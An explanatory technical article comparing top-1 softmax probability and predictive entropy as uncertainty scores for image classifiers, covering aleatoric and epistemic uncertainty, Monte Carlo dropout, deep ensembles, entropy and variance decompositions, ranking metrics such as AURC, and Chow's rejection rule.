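# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in image classifiers, and whether entropy or top-1 probability better flags errors

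## What an image classifier reports, and how its doubts are scored

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as ten for handwritten digits or a thousand for photographs in the ImageNet collection. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number that indicates how far a user can trust it. A hospital can then send the scans with the least certain classifications to a doctor, and a self-driving car can rely on its other sensors when the classification of a camera image is uncertain.

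A classifier's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the network has learned too little about images of that kind (epistemic uncertainty). In 2017, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal proposed a way for vision networks to estimate both. Most systems use a simpler method based on one number from the network's output. They flag predictions either when the highest class probability is low or when the entropy of all the class probabilities is high.

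### From logits to a predicted class

For each picture the network produces one raw score per class, which can be any real number. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its probability. The probabilities are positive and sum to one. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability and is the prediction. Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and fox outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted class is cat.

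Top-1 probability is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.67. Other names for it are maximum softmax probability and softmax response, the term that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use. Predictive entropy draws on the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With natural logarithms, the entropy in the example is 0.83. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes it peaks at log 3, about 1.10, when all are equally likely. High entropy means doubt, so entropy must be negated to serve as a confidence score (a number that ranks predictions from most to least trustworthy). *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) negates entropy in this way in its catalogue of scores computable from logits.

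Entropy can change while top-1 probability stays the same. If a classifier gives cat a probability of 0.67, entropy is 0.64 when dog gets all the remaining probability and 0.87 when dog and fox share it equally. If the softmax probabilities were the true ones, top-1 probability would be the best possible score for finding errors. A trained network only approximates the true probabilities, so entropy can do better or worse than top-1 probability.

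### Two reasons for doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data cannot remove. Suppose a handwritten digit is so blurred that it could be a 1 or a 7, and that half of all digits that look like this are 1s and half are 7s. A network that had learned this perfectly would output 0.5 for each, and training it on another million blurred digits would not improve that answer.

A network trained on horses, cows and zebras has epistemic uncertainty when it is shown a sharp photograph of an okapi. A zoologist would name the animal at once, but nothing in the training data determines what the network should output. Labelled photographs of okapis would remove the uncertainty.

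Softmax cannot express "none of these", since the three probabilities must sum to one whatever the picture shows. The okapi could therefore receive a high top-1 probability. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrated the problem with two classes. A single fitted curve, extended far beyond the training data and passed through the softmax, puts a distant point in class 1 with probability 1, although the range of plausible curves there is wide. They argued that people often misread softmax output as the model's confidence.

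The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two readings of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Writers on modelling later divided total uncertainty in the same way, and machine-learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard introduction, links the recent interest to practical applications and their safety requirements. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares the field's usage with that of physicists, observes that "epistemic" in machine learning usually refers fairly narrowly to uncertainty in the network's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce.

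The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either kind depending on the chosen model and its inputs. For example, no amount of training data could remove the doubt about the blurred digit, but adding a second, sharper scan of the same page as an input would.

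### Several plausible models

A trained network is one setting of perhaps millions of weights, and many other settings would fit the training data about as well. These settings largely agree on images like those in the training set but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, such as a picture of an okapi when the training set has none. The Bayesian approach puts a probability distribution over all the settings, updates it with the data, and averages the predictions of the settings that remain plausible. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it with a handful of plausible models.

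Monte Carlo dropout samples plausible models from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Users normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same picture through the network many times with different units missing, and averaged the results. They justified treating the runs as samples from plausible models by showing that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions.

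Their demonstration used a small network trained on handwritten digits and twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For each image they plotted 100 dropout runs. For the upright digit, the logits for class 1 were well above the others. Near the middle of the sequence, the ranges for different classes overlapped and the softmax output for the winning class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single run might have classified an image as 5 with high confidence.

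Deep ensembles are more direct but require more computation. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trained several networks separately, five by default, each on the entire training set, and averaged their probabilities. Random starting weights and a random order of examples made the networks different enough, and training each one on its own random resample of the data made results worse.

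Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard. In the explanation they report, networks with different starting weights reach distinct solutions, whereas dropout runs all stay close to one solution and so tend to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. They add that the ensembles' lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. Five networks also take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

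With several models, both scores are computed from the averaged probabilities, which can hide disagreement between the models. Suppose two networks each output 0.5 for 1 and 0.5 for 7 on the blurred digit. Suppose also that, on the okapi, one animal classifier outputs 1.0 for horse and another outputs 1.0 for zebra, which again averages to 0.5 and 0.5. Top-1 probability is 0.5 and predictive entropy is 0.69 in both cases. A user has to look at how much the models disagree to tell the ambiguous picture from the unfamiliar one.

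### Three jobs for one number

People want at least three things from a confidence score. For error detection, it should separate the classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. For out-of-distribution detection, it should flag images, such as the okapi, that are unlike the training data. For calibration, its value should match how often the classifier is right, so that predictions with a stated probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

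Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, studied both detection problems and found that top-1 probability helps with each, since correctly classified images tend to have higher values than misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. But the two tasks can require opposite decisions about the same image. An error detector should flag the blurred digit because the prediction has an even chance of being wrong, while an out-of-distribution detector should not, because blurred digits are a normal part of the training data.

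The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sorted predictions into bins by top-1 probability, took the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. Gillis and Trappenberg note that later networks are often better calibrated without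 any correction.

A confidence score can rank predictions well and still be badly calibrated. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give an example with two imaginary classifiers of stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.95. Its calibration error is zero, but its score can't help find the 5% of mistakes because every prediction has the same score. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and gives 0.6 to every right prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.4 because each score is 0.4 away from the actual accuracy of the predictions that receive it. An investor who used Model B and ignored every prediction marked 0.4 would never lose money, but Model A's scores would be more useful to an investor who had to act on every prediction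 and needed accurate probabilities.

### Measuring how well a score ranks

Take four predictions with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, of which the first and third are right.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here the right predictions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.5, which makes four pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.8, so AUROC is 3/4. A score no better than guessing has an AUROC of 1/2, as for Model A, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, as for Model B. For out-of-distribution detection the calculation is the same, with familiar and unfamiliar images in place of right and wrong predictions.

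The risk-coverage curve describes what happens when a system may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. Lowering the acceptance threshold one prediction at a time gives:

| Confidences accepted | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/4 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 1/2 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 3/4 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
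| all four | 1 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |

AURC, the area under this curve, is the mean of the four error rates, which is 1/3; lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed it as a performance measure for confidence scores in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) describe it as the foremost measure for classifiers that may abstain in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. The curve can fall steeply on real images. In the 2018 paper, a CIFAR-100 network with a 29% error rate misclassified about 6% of the images in the half with the highest top-1 probability.

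Both measures depend only on the order of the predictions. Squaring the four confidences gives 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25, which leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC is still 3/4 and AURC is still 1/3. But the average confidence drops from 0.70 to about 0.52, much closer to the actual accuracy of one half. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the general point that any order-preserving adjustment of the score can change its calibration but not which predictions the system accepts at a given coverage.

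Unlike AUROC, AURC reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as its ranking. Galil and colleagues imagine two classifiers that each give every prediction the same confidence, so neither ranks its predictions. One is wrong 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both have an AUROC of 1/2, but their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2. Geifman and colleagues tried to correct for this with excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same number of errors. In the four-prediction example, a perfect ranking would give error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, with a mean of 5/24, so the excess is 1/8. This only partly removes the effect of accuracy, since Galil and colleagues' two classifiers still have excess AURCs of 0.318 and 0.178. The effect matters little when comparing top-1 probability with entropy on one fixed classifier, because the accuracy is identical and any difference in AURC comes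 from the ranking.

A user also can't always see the part of the curve they care about from a single number. Galil and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers and found that EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But with top-1 probability as the score, no threshold raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's accuracy on accepted images above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half. Cattelan and Silva later traced the problem to the score. After they normalised the logits, without retraining, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached 98% accuracy on 55% of the images.

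## How a prediction's uncertainty is split into a data part and a model part

A network can learn how noisy its data are by predicting a variance along with each answer, and running it repeatedly with dropout shows how much its answers depend on the particular weights. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, combined both estimates in one vision network. They write that earlier Bayesian deep learning methods captured only one kind of uncertainty at a time.

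They worked on two tasks that require an answer for every pixel. Depth regression estimates how far away each point in a photograph is, and semantic segmentation sorts each pixel into a class such as road or footpath. Segmentation is classification repeated for each pixel, so the same formulas apply to a classifier that gives one answer per picture. The method is easiest to follow for depth, where the answer for each pixel is a single number.

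### Learning the noise from ordinary labels

An ordinary depth network outputs one number per pixel, and training minimises the squared error. This treats every pixel as equally reliable, although a textured scene with clear perspective lines supports a much more confident estimate than a blank wall does. Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output per pixel, the variance σ² of the noise to expect there. Statisticians call noise that varies with the input heteroscedastic. For a pixel with true depth y and predicted depth ŷ, the loss is

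L = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the true depth under a normal distribution with mean ŷ and variance σ². Training minimises its average over all pixels.

Nobody has to label pixels with their correct variance, because the ordinary depth labels already reveal the errors and the loss rewards a variance that matches them. If the error is 2, the loss depends on the predicted variance as follows:

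| Predicted variance | Error term | Log term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 1.61 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.32 |

The loss is lowest at a variance of 4, the square of the error. A smaller variance increases the penalty for the error. A larger one increases the log term, which stops the network from making that penalty negligible by predicting enormous uncertainty everywhere.

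The network's only input is the image, so it can't calculate its error on a new pixel. It can learn the typical error for pixels that look alike, because the average loss over those pixels is lowest when the predicted variance equals their average squared error. If the network's estimates for distant buildings typically miss by 2 metres, it will learn to predict a variance of about 4 for distant buildings, including those in new photographs. In Kendall and Gal's example images, the predicted variance was high at large depths, on reflective surfaces and along edges where one object hides another. By the same reasoning, a network that has memorised its training labels will learn variances that are too small for new images, because it makes almost no errors in training.

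In practice, the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, s = log σ², so the loss becomes ½ exp(−s)(y − ŷ)² + ½ s. This makes any real number a valid output and prevents division by zero. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal also replaced the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which penalises absolute errors instead of squared ones, because they found that it typically worked better for regression in vision.

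Dividing by the variance also changes what the network learns about depth. During training, each pixel pulls the predicted depth towards its label with a strength equal to the error divided by the variance (the derivative of the loss). An error of 2 pulls with strength 2 if the variance is 1, but only ½ if the variance is 4. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation. It makes training less sensitive to bad labels if something in the image indicates that the label may be wrong. For example, if a depth sensor often fails on mirrors, the network can learn to predict a high variance for mirrors, so the labels there have little effect. This doesn't protect against a random faulty label on an ordinary stretch of road.

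### Adding the spread between dropout runs

A network with one fixed set of weights can predict a variance, but that variance covers only noise in the data. To add model uncertainty, Kendall and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout with T runs per image. Each run t gave its own depth ŷₜ and its own variance σₜ². The total variance is approximately

Var(y) ≈ [(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²] + (1/T) Σₜ σₜ²

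The expression in square brackets is the variance of the predicted depths across runs, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the average predicted variance, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose four runs predict depths of 8, 10, 10 and 12 metres for a pixel, with predicted variances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The depths have a mean of 10 and a variance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2, which is the epistemic part. The average predicted variance, 0.5, is the aleatoric part. The total is 2.5, and four fifths of it comes from the model. More training photographs of similar scenes should bring the four depths closer together. If all four runs had predicted 10 metres, the epistemic part would be zero and the total would be 0.5.

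The two parts add up to the total variance because of the law of total variance. For any mixture of distributions, the variance equals the variance of their means plus the mean of their variances. The split is approximate because it uses a limited number of dropout runs to represent all the plausible networks.

### Noise on the logits

Unlike a plain depth network, a plain classifier indicates noise through its softmax output. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 describes an unpredictable label, and an output of 0.99 and 0.01 describes a nearly certain one. Kendall and Gal call heteroscedastic classifiers "peculiar" because the uncertainty in any classification task already depends on the input. They still built one because they wanted loss attenuation for classification too.

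Their classifier outputs two numbers for each class, a logit fₖ and a noise level σₖ. Training then draws random noise εₖ from a standard normal distribution, adds σₖεₖ to each logit, and applies the softmax to the result. It repeats this S times and averages the probability of the correct class c. The loss is the negative logarithm of that average:

L = −log [(1/S) Σₛ exp(xₛ,c − log Σⱼ exp xₛ,ⱼ)], where xₛ,ₖ = fₖ + σₖεₛ,ₖ

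Each exponential is the softmax probability of class c in draw s, written in a form that avoids numerical overflow. Random draws are needed because no exact formula is known for the average of a softmax over normally distributed logits. Kendall and Gal write the expression without the minus sign, as a log-likelihood, so training must maximise it.

The noise can raise or lower the loss, depending on the label. For example, if a network's logits are 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the probability of cat without noise is 0.88. If the noise level for cat is high, training might use two draws, one that raises the cat logit by 4 and one that lowers it by 4. The probability of cat is then 0.998 in the first draw and 0.12 in the second, for an average of 0.56. The noise reduces the loss from 2.13 to 0.82 if the label is dog, but increases it from 0.13 to 0.58 if the label is cat. In this example, the noise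 lowers the average loss only if more than about a quarter of such images are labeled dog.

The network could have reached a probability of 0.56 without noise by outputting logits of 0.23 and 0. For any list of averaged probabilities, some set of noise-free logits gives the same list. So the extra output does not widen the range of predictions a classifier can make, and its benefit must come from how it changes training.

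For depth, Kendall and Gal could report both parts as variances in the same units. For segmentation, they reported what they called "aleatoric entropy" as the data part and the variance of the logits across dropout runs as the model part. These have different units, so they do not add up to a total. Elsewhere in the paper, they summarise a dropout classifier's uncertainty by the entropy of its averaged probabilities. This predictive entropy combines both kinds of uncertainty.

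Logit variance can also overstate disagreement between dropout runs, because adding the same constant to every logit in a run leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, if one run outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 and another outputs 5, 4 and 3, the logits differ but both runs give the same probabilities.

### Splitting the entropy of the average

The more common split for classifiers works with the probabilities. Let pₜ be the list of class probabilities from model t, where the models can be dropout runs or members of a deep ensemble, and let p̄ be the average of these lists. Then

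H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + I

The left side is predictive entropy. The first term on the right is expected entropy, the average of the models' own entropies, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. It can't be negative, because the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities is never lower than the average of their entropies.

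Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, so that an even choice between two classes has an entropy of exactly 1. The following table applies the formula to pairs of models with two classes:

| Outputs of the two models | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
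| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

In the first row, each model gives a fairly high probability to a different class, and slightly more than half of the entropy counts as epistemic. In the second, both models give the two classes equal probability, and all of the entropy counts as aleatoric. The average prediction is the same in both rows, as it was for the blurred digit and the okapi, so any score computed from it, including predictive entropy and top-1 probability, is also the same.

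Mutual information measures how much the true label would reveal about which model is right. Suppose the two models in the first row are equally plausible at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the label turns out to be the first class, the model that gave that class a probability of 0.9 becomes nine times as plausible as the other. The two models now have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the label has removed 0.531 bits of uncertainty. The second class would remove the same amount. In the second row, both models gave the label the same probability, so it reveals nothing about which is right.

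Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, used this difference to choose a score for detecting adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them with high confidence. A detector based on predictive entropy would raise false alarms on naturally ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, whereas mutual information should stay low on them.

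They also pointed out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it must be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. An attack that pushes the averaged probability of a wrong class towards 1 therefore lowers both measures as a side effect. This can also happen without an attack. If every model in an ensemble classifies an okapi as a zebra with probability 0.99, the split assigns almost no uncertainty of either kind to the prediction.

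Mutual information measures how much the predictions of different models vary, so it is zero for a single network, and all of that network's entropy counts as aleatoric. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) therefore assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to a learner that uses a single network, however little data it has learned from. Even with several models, expected entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that this estimate can be poor.

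### Where the entropy split comes from

Kendall and Gal never mention mutual information in their paper, and the only formula in which they add an aleatoric and an epistemic part is the variance formula for regression. Some later papers nevertheless credit them with the entropy split. *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) cites them for it, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) includes them in a list of references for it.

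The formula appears six years earlier in work on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this reduction directly takes a lot of computation, because the program has to update its distribution over the parameters for every possible label of every candidate example. The entropy of that distribution is also very hard to compute when there are many parameters.

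Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by noting that the expected reduction is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so a label gives as much information about the parameters as the parameters give about the label. The program can therefore compute predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which requires only class probabilities. In the two-model example, both calculations give 0.531 bits. The researchers named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects examples on which individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions.

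Houlsby and colleagues subtracted expected entropy because a program that requests labels where predictive entropy is highest may keep returning to examples with inherently noisy labels, from which it learns little. They described the distinction as one between "model" and "observation" uncertainty, and tested the method on Gaussian process classifiers, not neural networks.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were applied to the formula later. In *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived the same difference of entropies, called the expected entropy aleatoric, and described the difference as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Their longer paper, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), presents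 the entropy split alongside a variance split based on the law of total variance. Both papers deal with regression, but Shaker and Hüllermeier credit Depeweg and colleagues with the approach and note that it also applies in other settings.

In the longer paper, Depeweg and colleagues demonstrate why the split is useful. They generated 750 points from a wavy curve whose noise varied along its length, with most points in three clusters and few in between. Mutual information was high in the gaps between clusters, where new data would help most, but predictive entropy did not pick out those regions. The researchers then used each score to choose new points to label for 150 rounds, and measured the resulting network's average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. Choosing by mutual information gave −1.79 and choosing by predictive entropy gave −1.92. On a second problem, in which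 the two scores behaved alike, the results were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06.

Accounts of the history differ in emphasis. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with both the measure and the split. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the underlying ideas to Dennis Lindley's work on experimental design in 1956 and David MacKay's on active learning in 1992. They credit Gal's 2016 thesis with stating that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and a 2017 paper by Gal and others with linking that statement to the entropy formula. Judging by the papers themselves, the mathematics was in place by 2011 and the present labels date from 2017.

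Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) also applied the formula to image classifiers in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. They estimated mutual information from dropout runs and compared it with other ways of choosing handwritten digits to label. They started with 20 labelled digits, added 10 at a time and averaged results over three repetitions. The table gives the number of digits each method acquired before the test error fell to 5%.

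| Score used to choose digits | Digits acquired |
|---|---|
| One minus top-1 probability | 295 |
| Mutual information | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 355 |
| Average standard deviation of the class probabilities | 695 |
| Random choice | 835 |

The first three are close, and three repetitions on one easy dataset are too few to rank them reliably. Still, mutual information did not beat top-1 probability at the task Houlsby and colleagues designed it for, possibly because few clean handwritten digits have inherently uncertain labels, so subtracting expected entropy removes little noise.

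Measuring a prediction's uncertainty serves a different purpose from choosing what to label. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, while later users read it as uncertainty about the label. Both readings are possible because the formula is symmetric.

### Splitting the variance of the probabilities

Kwon, Won and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification using Bayesian neural networks in classification*, proposed a variance split for classifiers that uses probabilities instead of logits. *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) lists their objections to Kendall and Gal's version. Logit variance describes the network's raw scores, not its predictions. Kendall and Gal's method also doesn't account for the class probabilities already determining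 the variance of a class label. It treats the noise on each logit as independent, so the aleatoric part can't show which classes the network confuses with each other.

For one class, let pₜ be its probability in run t and p̄ the average of these. The split is

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) + (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²

An event with probability p, coded as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, has variance p(1 − p). The first term on the right is therefore the average variance within each run, which is the aleatoric part. The second term is the variance of the probability between runs, which is the epistemic part. The full version is a matrix with a row and a column for each class. Its off-diagonal entries show which pairs of classes are alternative labels for the same image.

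The models that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a total variance of 0.25 for either class, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. Two models that both output (0.5, 0.5) also have a total of 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric. The variance split separates the two cases, as the entropy split does, but it counts 64% of the first pair's uncertainty as epistemic, compared with 53% for entropy. A rule such as "collect more data when over 60% of the uncertainty is epistemic" would therefore apply to the first pair under the variance split but not under the entropy split.

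The two forms are nevertheless closely related. Smith and Gal replaced log p in the entropy formula with its first-order approximation, p − 1. Entropy then becomes Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), and mutual information becomes the variance of the probabilities between runs, summed over the classes. For the pair of disagreeing models, this gives 0.32, while the exact value is 0.368 in natural-log units. Smith and Gal suggested that the approximation explains why researchers got good results from the variance between dropout runs, even though they had little justification for using it.

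Small changes to the formula can still matter. The score that performed poorly in Gal and colleagues' digit experiment also measured spread between dropout runs, but it took the square root for each class before averaging over classes. This gives relatively more weight to small fluctuations in unlikely classes, which may be part of why it needed 695 digits.

### The cost of each estimate

Kendall and Gal's aleatoric estimate needs only one run of the network. A depth network has one extra output per pixel, and a classifier draws its noise after computing the logits, so it processes the image only once. Their network took 150 milliseconds for a 640 × 480 image on an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card, and they report that the aleatoric part adds negligible computation.

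The epistemic estimate used 50 dropout runs per image, which often made the network 50 times slower. At 150 milliseconds per run, 50 runs take 7.5 seconds, far too slow for a moving car. The slowdown depends on the network's design. This network had dropout after every convolutional layer, so each run had to start again from the image, and limited memory on the graphics card made it hard to process many runs in parallel. A network with dropout in only its last few layers can compute the earlier layers once and repeat the rest.

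The entropy split has no comparable shortcut for its aleatoric part, because expected entropy is an average over models. A deep ensemble needs fewer runs than Monte Carlo dropout, but Wimmer and colleagues observe that the computation needed for training usually limits it to between five and ten networks. They expect such a small sample to miss some less likely but plausible models, which particularly affects the epistemic estimate. The number of networks also caps that estimate, because the mutual information of M equally weighted models can't exceed log M. For five networks the maximum is 2.3 bits, even on ImageNet, where the predictive entropy over a thousand classes can approach 10 bits.

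## What theory says about top-1 probability and entropy

With two classes, top-1 probability and entropy rank images identically, because the second probability is always one minus the first. If the predicted class has probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1. The image with the higher top-1 probability therefore always has the lower entropy, and the two scores have the same AUROC and the same AURC.

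With three or more classes, the orders can differ. Entropies in this section use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat.

| Class probabilities | Top-1 probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The second image has a higher top-1 probability than the first, but also higher entropy. If these are the true probabilities, the classifier is wrong on 50% of images like the first and 45% of images like the second, so top-1 probability ranks them correctly. Entropy is lower for the first image because only two classes are possible. Having fewer possible classes would help someone who could ask follow-up questions to identify the class, but the classifier makes only one guess.

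A dataset can have many classes and still behave almost like a two-class problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) expect the scores to differ little when a classifier is usually uncertain among only a few classes. Their example is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

### The range of entropy at a fixed top-1 probability

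Uncertainty about the label has two parts: whether the predicted class is right and, if it is wrong, which other class is right. Entropy adds them up:

H = h(p) + (1 − p) · H(other classes)

The last factor is the entropy of the other classes' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one. With K classes it can't exceed log(K − 1), the value it takes when the others are equally likely. This gives Fano's inequality:

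H ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) log(K − 1)

*Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) dates Fano's inequality to 1952, although he formally published it only in 1961. Information theorists mostly use it to show that high entropy implies a high error rate.

For a given top-1 probability p, entropy is lowest when the remaining probability is concentrated in as few classes as possible. If p is at least 0.5, one other class can hold all of it, and the entropy is h(p). If p is 0.3, no other class can have more than 0.3, so the lowest-entropy distribution is 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the resulting limits.

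| Top-1 probability | Lowest entropy | Highest, 10 classes | Highest, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.55 | 3.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 2.15 | 5.45 |

Two images with the same entropy can also have very different top-1 probabilities. With 1,000 classes, an image with an entropy of 1.02 could have a top-1 probability anywhere from 0.42 to 0.90. If the probabilities are true, the chance of an error is between 10% and 58%.

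When predictions are confident, entropy and top-1 probability have much less room to rank images differently. Even with 1,000 classes, an image with a top-1 probability of 0.99 can have higher entropy than one at 0.98, but not higher than one at 0.97. How often trained networks come near these mathematical limits has to be measured by experiment.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a system can decline to classify an image, for example by passing it to a person. Declining has a loss of c, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a right answer has no loss. If the most likely class has true probability p, answering with that class has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, and decline when it is more. Each decision affects the loss on only one image, so this rule also minimizes the expected total loss.

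This is Chow's rule. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Soft Dice Confidence*, credit it to work Chow published between 1957 and 1970. The calculation doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, because every wrong answer carries the same penalty.

In practice, it can be hard to assign a penalty to declining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider two alternatives. A user can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. They prove that both goals lead to the same rule with a different threshold.

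Suppose a system can accept only half of its images, a coverage of 50%, and that half the images have a top-1 probability of 0.9 and half have 0.6. Accepting the 0.9 group gives an error rate of 10%, while accepting the 0.6 group gives 40%. A system that accepts the lowest-entropy images first can still end up with the 0.6 group. If the 0.6 images have all their remaining probability on one class, their entropy is 0.67. If the 0.9 images have theirs spread evenly over 999 classes, their entropy is 1.02.

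Therefore, no other score can beat top-1 probability at any coverage or on expected AURC. If a classifier doesn't always pick the most likely class, the best score is the true probability of the class it picks.

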